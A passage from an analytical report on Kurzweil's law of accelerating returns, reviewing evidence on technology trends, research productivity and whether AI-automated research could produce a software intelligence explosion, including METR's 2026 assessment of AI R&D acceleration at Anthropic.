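where K is the typical size of a year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The first term inside the root comes from future shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year. With K = 0.15, roughly their value for solar panels, and 20 years of data, a forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 1.8 after ten years, 2.6 after 20 and 3.7 after 30.

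Errors of this size matter less for a technology that improves quickly. If the price of computation halves every 16 months, a price forecast that is wrong by a factor of eight misses the date by only four years. So Kurzweil's method is reasonable for predicting when a given amount of hardware will become affordable. Nothing in these studies supports using it to predict the date of an invention, which has no price history.

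Declines at a constant percentage rate are also exponential progress; accelerating returns would require the rate to rise. The best evidence for such acceleration comes from an earlier paper by Nagy, Farmer and others, *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They analysed six measures of data storage, transmission and computation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. For all six, they rejected a constant doubling time in favour of a shrinking one. This supports Kurzweil's claim for information technology over the long run. Nagy and his colleagues also asked whether such trends could last, and the figures for recent chips suggest that this acceleration has not.

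Selection bias affects all this work because researchers can only study technologies that somebody kept records of, and people tend to keep records of technologies that are doing well. Farmer and Lafond also left out the 13 technologies that did not clearly improve.

### Aircraft speed

Passenger aircraft are the standard counterexample. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 km/h, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900. At that rate of growth, airliners would have reached roughly 18,000 km/h by 2024. They still cruise at about 900 because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and fuel is expensive.

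Concorde, a successor to subsonic airliners, began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976, but only 14 entered airline service. Airlines retired them in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced them. A new method can work and outperform the old one on the most closely watched measure, in this case speed, but still lose to it on cost.

Flying did become far safer and cheaper. A defender of Kurzweil could say that progress moved to the qualities customers wanted more. But if the measure of progress can change whenever the old one levels off, almost any history will look like continuous improvement. Kurzweil's narrower law from 2024 avoids this problem by covering only information technologies, but that means it is no longer a law about technology in general.

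### Counting inventions and counting benefits

The physicist Jonathan Huebner reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. Huebner calculated that by 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600.

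Huebner's figures measure innovations per person, so they are compatible with a large increase in the total number. The world had a little over half a billion people in 1600 and about 6.5 billion in 2005, so the same rate per person means about four innovations a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005. The figures suggest that each person contributes less, but they don't show whether technology as a whole is advancing faster.

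Kurzweil objected that the list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. The criticism is fair but applies equally to his own chart of major events. The futurist John Smart argued that much innovation now happens inside machines, where historians and users do not notice it. A car's engine software may contain hundreds of improvements that no history book will list. The editors of a history also need time to recognize what was important, which would make recent decades look less innovative than they were. Fading memory of earlier inventions has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is stronger, so counts of inventions cannot settle the dispute.

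An alternative is to measure what people get out of technology, which has improved much more slowly. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, a factor of about 190,000. American life expectancy rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 79 in 2024. Medicine has benefited from sequencing, but knowing a patient's genes is only one step towards a treatment, and the cost of the other steps has not fallen as much.

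Similarly, computer components can improve much faster than the performance users experience. Tuomi quotes Moore's complaint in 1997 that many tasks took longer on a 196-megahertz Pentium with Windows 95 than on an older machine with less than a third of the clock speed, because the software had grown. Forecasts of general intelligence based on computation per dollar have to assume that intelligence improves as fast as the hardware.

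### Kurzweil's forecasts, graded

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made detailed forecasts for 2009 and 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements, which volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group graded them more harshly than the first. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 in the same way in 2020.

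| Forecasts | Graders | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| For 2009 | Second group | 30% | 57% |
| For 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |

Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 127 of 147 in another version. Some of the difference comes from how people divide and interpret the statements. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but most local roads would still be conventional. One grader marked this as one false prediction and one true one, though the second was almost certain to come true.

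Percentages like these are hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Guessing would score below 50%, since most specific statements about the future are false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a wider review, includes Kurzweil among its five case studies and finds that experts in general are overconfident about AI.

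The graders unanimously rejected five of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, all concerning virtual reality, including that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images and that artificial touch would be convincing. One of the best-rated forecasts was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed in 2020 that Kurzweil had done worst on hardware and biology and better on software. He had expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, and several of his forecasts about speech recognition and translation had come true only in the preceding few years.

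Some readers think Kurzweil is usually right but about ten years early, while others think everything takes twice as long as he expects. In 1999 he forecast human-level AI for 2029, which these corrections would move to 2039 and 2059 respectively. No one has properly tested either rule, and an average delay across wearable computers, medicine and virtual reality may not apply to AI.

In May 2006, Kurzweil made a forecast about the route to AI, telling Kelly that researchers would work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. That time has now passed, and they have not done so. Yet AI has advanced much faster than most of his critics expected. In 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent AI was possible a century later but less likely than enthusiasts supposed. In 2026, he was explaining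 an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis to his readers.

Machine-learning researchers' forecasts have also moved towards Kurzweil's date. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In their 2023 survey, the date was 2047. That is still 18 years later than Kurzweil's date of 2029, but his forecast was for machines passing a Turing test, which is a lower standard.

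Machines have already passed an easier version of that test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that when GPT-4.5 was told to play a human character, people who chatted with both it and a person for five minutes picked the model as the human 73% of the time. A five-minute chat mostly tests whether a model sounds like a person. In Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, each judge questions the machine for two hours, which is long enough to teach it something new and see whether it has learned.

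## Whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder

Kurzweil's law includes a causal claim, that technology accelerates because each advance helps people make the next one. Price trends alone are not enough to test this claim, because research effort has also grown enormously. Steady progress could come from discoveries that make later ones easier, or from more and more researchers working on harder and harder problems.

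### The research equation

Economists separate these two explanations with a short equation:

dA/dt = c L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is research effort (for example, the number of researchers), t is time and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much progress increases when more people work at once. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If λ = 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. As technology advances, each researcher adds more if φ is positive and less if it is negative.

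Suppose research effort stays constant, and technology starts at a level of 1 and at first grows by 2% a year:

| φ | Level after 25 years | Growth rate after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.41 | 1% |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4% |

Growth is exponential only when φ = 1. If φ is below 1, the growth rate keeps falling, even when φ is positive and earlier discoveries help later ones. If φ is above 1, technology becomes infinite at a definite date, which is year 50 for φ = 2. The first three levels differ by less than 20% after 25 years, so distinguishing these cases takes long records.

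In Kurzweil's basic model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the existing stock, which is the equation with φ = 1 and constant human effort. The economist Paul Romer also assumed φ = 1 in an influential 1990 model of economic growth. According to *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), Romer accepted that growth would stall if a larger stock of knowledge made discovery harder, but saw no recent evidence of this. When φ = 1, more researchers should mean faster growth, but the US economy has grown by about 2% a year for 200 years while research spending has risen substantially. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones therefore proposed that φ is below 1.

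In Jones's version, technology can still grow exponentially if research effort does. The growth rate of technology is c L^λ A^(φ−1). If effort grows at a rate n, the first factor pushes the growth rate up by λn a year, while the second pulls it down by (1 − φ) times the growth rate itself. The two balance when technology grows at

g = λn / (1 − φ).

For example, with λ = 1, φ = −1 and effort growing by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. A plot of technology alone would show a perfect exponential. But if effort stopped growing, technology's growth rate would fall to 1% after 25 years and 0.5% after 75. Over those 75 years, technology would double instead of growing 4.5-fold. The number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because researchers are part of the population.

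### What it took to sustain Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, looks for evidence on φ by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. This ratio, called research productivity, stays constant if λ and φ are both 1. To count researchers consistently over decades, the paper divides research spending by the wages of highly educated workers.

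"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the research effort behind Moore's law from the research spending of more than 35 companies. For a conglomerate such as IBM, it counts only a share of the spending, based on how many of the company's patents concerned semiconductors. Transistor counts doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell 18-fold.

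The decline is less severe than it sounds, because transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same period. Spread over 21.5 doublings, an 18-fold rise means each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If λ = 1, this corresponds to φ of about 0.8. A researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971, so earlier progress made further progress easier, but not enough for a fixed number of researchers to sustain exponential growth. Under these assumptions, if research effort had stopped growing, the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to four within about 14 years.

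The researchers found declines in most other fields too. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) also gives more cautious estimates, which allow for the possibility that the average graduate has become less able as more people go to college. If so, the main figures overstate the growth in effective researchers. The table shows some of the estimates, with the φ they imply if λ = 1.

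| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.8 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | −1.5 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | −0.6 |
| Corn yields, counting seed research | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | −5.4 |
| Cotton yields, counting seed research | 1969–2009 | −2.4% | −0.8 |
| Cotton yields, also counting crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | 2.7 |

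Even by the cautious estimate, the number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law rose about 12-fold. The exponents for different fields are not directly comparable, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip is a very different achievement from doubling a corn yield. The two cotton estimates also differ widely because they count different research. Taken literally, φ = 2.7 would mean that cotton yields become infinite on a particular date.

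These figures also can't separate λ from φ. The chip data fit λ = 1 and φ = 0.8 just as well as λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.9. In the second case, part of the fall in research productivity comes from researchers duplicating each other's work rather than from a shortage of ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention a suggestion that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends, which would have this effect.

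### Disputes about the measurement

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark, since it counts going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 as the same progress as going from 20 billion to 40 billion. Judged by transistors added, researchers have become vastly more productive. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it doesn't support Kurzweil's argument, because he predicts steady or rising percentage growth. The objection also doesn't apply to Bloom and colleagues' data on new drugs, because they counted approvals. Research effort rose ninefold after 1970, and approvals per researcher had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then recovered somewhat, leaving a fivefold decline by 2014.

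Fort and colleagues raise a more serious objection. Bloom and colleagues often infer the supply of ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and many other things. Fort and colleagues therefore matched US patents from 1976 to 2021 to the companies that received them, and examined separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth.

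One study found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, as did frequently cited and breakthrough patents per dollar. When a company raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by 2.6% at the start of the period and by 4.8% at the end. Growth in a company's patents also continued to predict growth in its sales per worker, but the growth left over after accounting for patents declined. The older finding that patents per dollar were falling still holds among publicly traded companies, but these account for a shrinking share of patents.

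The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Patents per dollar measure new ideas per unit of effort, so a rise is evidence that φ is above zero. Kurzweil's argument requires φ to be at least 1, which means that ideas per researcher must grow at least as fast as the stock of ideas. A field with φ = 0.8 could produce more patents per researcher every year and still need more researchers to maintain its growth rate.

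Patents are also an uneven measure, since companies can patent smaller steps than they used to. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many ideas never become patents. They also suggest that companies may now benefit less from each other's ideas, which would weaken Kurzweil's feedback loop even if each company's own research were as productive as ever.

One of their findings does support Kurzweil's view that new fields take over from old ones. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, while the combined share of information, management and professional services rose to 66%. Much US inventive effort evidently moved to other industries as older ones matured.

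### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a version of the rising-difficulty argument about the brain in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 essay in MIT Technology Review. They argued that Kurzweil's law only extends past trends and that such laws "will work until they don't". They also wrote that faster hardware would not be enough, because programs with human-level intelligence would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition.

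They expected a "complexity brake" to slow that understanding down. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they say that scientists need increasingly specialized knowledge and increasingly complex theories as they go deeper into a natural system. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution shaped each brain structure for its own task. They also say, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, that the brain is finite and obeys physical laws, so the brake would not last forever. In terms of the equation, they think φ is low or negative for neuroscience. Some evidence for this mechanism comes from outside neuroscience. Another economist, Benjamin Jones, found in 2009 that as knowledge grows, inventors are older when they make their first invention and work in larger teams.

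Kurzweil replied about a week later, complaining in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he parodied. The longer extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) contain three main arguments.

The first compares Kurzweil's law to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and Kurzweil thinks the same is true of individual projects and technology as a whole. Averaging can make a trend smooth, but it cannot make it exponential. The projects are also far from independent, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and they often depend on the same suppliers and face the same technical obstacles.

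Kurzweil also says that Allen confuses a single method with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, but as their limits became clear, "research pressure grew for the next paradigm". This plausibly explains why successors appear, but research pressure raises L, not φ. If a successor arrives because companies put more people and money into finding one, the trend depends on continued growth in effort, as Charles Jones's model implies.

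Kurzweil's third argument concerns the brain's complexity. He estimates that the genome encodes the brain's initial design in only tens of millions of bytes. That is far too little to specify 100 trillion connections one by one, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. He is right that not every circuit can have a separate design. But a short description can still be very hard to find. A modern encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and nobody can find it by trying all the possibilities.

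The next 15 years did not go quite as either side expected. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three routes to the necessary software in Allen's argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Developers of language models took the third route. They did not need a detailed theory of cognition to build systems that prove theorems and write software, so slow progress in neuroscience was less of an obstacle than Allen and Greaves thought. The other dispute in this report is whether this route leads to general intelligence.

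### Chollet's argument for linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet, who later designed the ARC tests, argues that science progresses only linearly even though the resources going into it grow exponentially. He cites estimates that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew tenfold every 50 years. Yet he judges that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He agrees with Kurzweil that discoveries make further research easier, but thinks the rising difficulty of important work cancels this out.

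Chollet illustrates the point with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact for 100 points of effort. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet interprets this as an exponential decline, which would mean that exponentially growing effort produces linear progress.

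His own setup leads to a different conclusion. The best choices are roughly the discoveries with the most impact per point of effort, and working out their value gives a total impact close to

816 × √(number of researchers).

This formula predicts 816 for the first researcher, 338 for the second and 259 for the third, close to the results of his simulation. It holds until researchers have claimed about two thirds of the impact available in the field. Until then, four times as many researchers achieve twice as much in total, so if effort grows exponentially, progress does too, at half the rate. This is the earlier example with λ = 1 and φ = −1. Progress levels off only when the field is nearly exhausted, which makes its history an S-curve, as Kurzweil would expect of a single method.

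Chollet's more important claim is that returns also diminish from one new field to the next. He assumes that the number of possible paradigm shifts is finite and that researchers find the most valuable ones first. New fields would then keep appearing but matter less and less, much as Modis expects of successive S-curves. Chollet offers no data on this, and says that his model is only something "you've read on a random blog". He notes that if the supply of discoveries were infinite, progress would be proportional to effort.

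He later added a link to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting evidence. They asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from different decades and found little sign that recent ones were more important, despite the huge growth in science. Their survey is better evidence than one person's impression, but it still relies on opinions about importance. Progress can also look linear or exponential depending on how it is measured. For example, the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades, while the number of doublings grew linearly.

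### Nordhaus's economic tests

If each discovery made the next one sufficiently easier, the effect should eventually appear in the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for early signs of this. He defines the singularity as a point after which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply.

In his model, this depends on how easily companies can replace workers and other conventional inputs with computers and software. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Then, if computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, companies use about 14% more of it per worker, so its share of spending rises slightly. As that share grows, economic growth accelerates, although the underlying technology improves at a constant 10% a year. With an elasticity below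 1, the share would shrink instead, and the inputs that machines could not replace would hold growth back. So economic growth could accelerate even without accelerating returns in research.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. One was that productivity growth would be speeding up, but it was slowing down. Another was that capital's share of income would be heading towards 100%. Hanson reports that four of the six predictions failed because the data showed the opposite trend. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not come before 2100.

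These tests are good evidence that the computers of the past few decades did not cause explosive economic growth, but much weaker evidence about a new technology that is still small. Suppose AI produces 1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2%. Total growth is then about 3%. Three years earlier it was 2.1%, too close to 2% to distinguish from ordinary variation. After six more years of doubling, growth would reach 38%. Nordhaus could reply that the doubling would stop once AI ran into work it could not do. But data on spreadsheets and databases cannot show where that point lies for systems that can do far more kinds of work.

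### Thorstad's critique of the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the idea that AI systems will improve themselves and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and that defenders of the idea give too little reason to expect such growth. He doubts it because research usually gets harder, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and computers have become enormously faster without a matching rise in intelligence.

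The philosopher David Chalmers defended the singularity hypothesis by assuming that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad objects that this assumption itself needs proof. If each further gain in intelligence is harder to achieve, a designer that is 10% better may produce an improvement of much less than 10%.

He is right that the defenders need to justify their growth assumptions, and Bloom's findings make φ ≥ 1 a poor default. But even with diminishing returns, a large change can happen before growth fades. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who disputes that rising difficulty prevents rapid AI progress, quotes a calculation by Ramez Naam. Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as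 itself.

Naam's figure ignores what the team has already achieved. If a team with an intelligence of 1 can build a mind of 2, then under the same rule that mind can build one of about 2.8 in the same time. Its successors reach 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones approach a limit of 4, four times the intelligence of the original team. The units are invented and nobody knows whether a square law applies, but the example shows why a critic has to estimate how fast returns diminish, not just show that they do. A system could also transform the economy while falling far short of being "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than humans.

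### What physical limits can settle

Matter and energy are finite, so technology cannot grow without limit, and φ cannot stay above 1 forever. Kurzweil accepts this, and his forecasts do not depend on infinite growth.

Computer chips are still some way from the physical limits of computation. A principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961 sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Nvidia's H100 chip uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per calculation. If a calculation erases 1,000 bits (a rough guess), chips could become over 200,000 times as efficient before they reached the limit. That is about 18 doublings, which would take 36 years if each took two years. Reversible computing, an experimental approach that avoids erasing bits, could in principle go further.

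Physics does not rule out general intelligence either, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. But a technology can stall long before it reaches a physical limit. The cost per transistor stopped falling with the chips of 2012, when chips were even further from Landauer's limit than they are now.

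## Whether AI that does research brings acceleration back

The economist Charles Jones developed a model that explains why ever more researchers may produce only steady growth. In that model, the supply of human researchers limits growth. In 2017, he and two colleagues derived conditions under which automation would make growth accelerate, or even become infinite. If AI does the research, better software has the same effect as adding researchers, so research effort grows along with the technology. This argument does not depend on there being a law of acceleration in history.

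### When software does the research

The efficiency of AI software can be measured by how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computation needed to train a model to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort L is proportional to A. The research equation, dA/dt = c L^λ A^φ, becomes

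dA/dt = c A^(λ + φ).

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth accelerates only if φ is above 1. With AI researchers, it is enough for λ + φ to be above 1. If λ is 0.75, for example, φ only has to exceed 0.25. The table shows two cases with λ = 0.75, c = 1 and a starting level of 1:

| Years | Software level if φ = 0.5 | Software level if φ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.4 |
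| 3 | 256 | 4.8 |
| 4 | infinite | 6.3 |

In the first case, λ + φ is 1.25, and each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes about 0.64 years and the second 0.54, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In the second case, λ + φ is 0.25, and each doubling takes 68% longer than the one before. After four years with a constant number of human researchers, software would have improved ninefold in the first case and 3.7-fold in the second.

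AI does all the research in both columns, so full automation alone does not produce runaway growth. The statistician I. J. Good missed this in 1965, when he wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates for software

λ and φ are hard to measure separately, but λ + φ is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is above 1. This ratio is roughly the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. It is 1.5 in the first column of the table and 0.5 in the second.

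Researchers at Epoch AI estimated the ratio for several kinds of software in 2024. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A later Forethought model uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers both columns. Its results also depend on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The modellers gave about a 60% chance that such a feedback loop would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

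Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the ratio exactly 1. They then estimate how much a more capable model adds to research effort, instead of assuming that effort rises in proportion to efficiency. On past trends, raising a model's score by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires software that is roughly 15% more efficient, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point also raises research productivity by at least 15%. From reported productivity gains, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is too little to sustain the loop.

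That conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the ratio rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7.3%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. They quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. They call their calibration very rough and think the 9% is rising. It seems safest to conclude that the loop is near the threshold and that we can't tell from public data which side it is on.

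### Computation for experiments

AI systems that do research also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. If the amount of hardware is fixed, a million AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose thinking and experiments contribute equally at first, and the number of AI researchers then rises 100-fold on the same experimental hardware:

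| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 30-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double the effective effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model implies that researchers can largely replace computation. The other, which accounts for the growing size of the models researchers need to experiment on, implies that they can hardly replace it.

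Better judgement about which experiments to run would ease this constraint. A company that needed half as many experiments to get the same result would gain about as much as it would from doubling its hardware for experiments.

Training also takes time. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can complete at most four successive generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers work. But hardware is not fixed in practice. More capable models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop. It is slower than the software loop because chips and data centers take time to build.

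### Research that AI still does badly

Suppose training costs come equally from two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but cannot improve the other. The total cost then falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI works through the problems it is good at and then stalls on the rest. Some of those problems also leave little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed.

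They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take expensive training runs to test. An acceleration could also remain narrow, with AI becoming extremely good at improving algorithms but not much better at other work people pay for.

Deciding what to research may be one of the steps that limit progress. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The test has only 92 pairs, so Fable 5's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and the model may have done barely better than chance.

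Baig and colleagues measured how well models agree with experts about which project is worth doing, and a model that disagrees could occasionally be right. But in METR's November tests, staff also found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI appears to be better at pursuing a research goal than at choosing one. If people have to keep choosing the goals, their time could become the bottleneck.

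### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

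The team compared the rate at which Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
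| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, a speed of 1.9 would have been about 1.2 without AI's contribution.

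The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up, since nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's progress had already sped up in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in speed, could explain the scores of the public models alone. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

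Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which one would need to tell whether the loop is close to sustaining itself. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

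Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it said publicly that AI was doing so, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a speed-up of more than two plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

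The team did not find AI improving itself without people. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, researchers may not notice a bottleneck until they reach it.

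### Measuring researchers directly

Benchmark trends can speed up for many reasons, so METR has also tried to measure how much AI helps individuals. In its first experiment, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

A second experiment began that August with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust its results. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed probably benefited least from it, which would make the estimated gain too small. The researchers also could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

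METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast.

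That is a large gain from replacing one model with another released about four months later. But the task was about as easy to check as any in research, since a participant only has to time the script. The speed-up is also measured in human hours and leaves out the computation the AI used, so a lab short of chips might gain less.

Other estimates rely on weaker evidence. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. The first experiment is a good reason to distrust such self-reports. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If the code is as good as before, all the economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's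 output, though some colleagues disagree.

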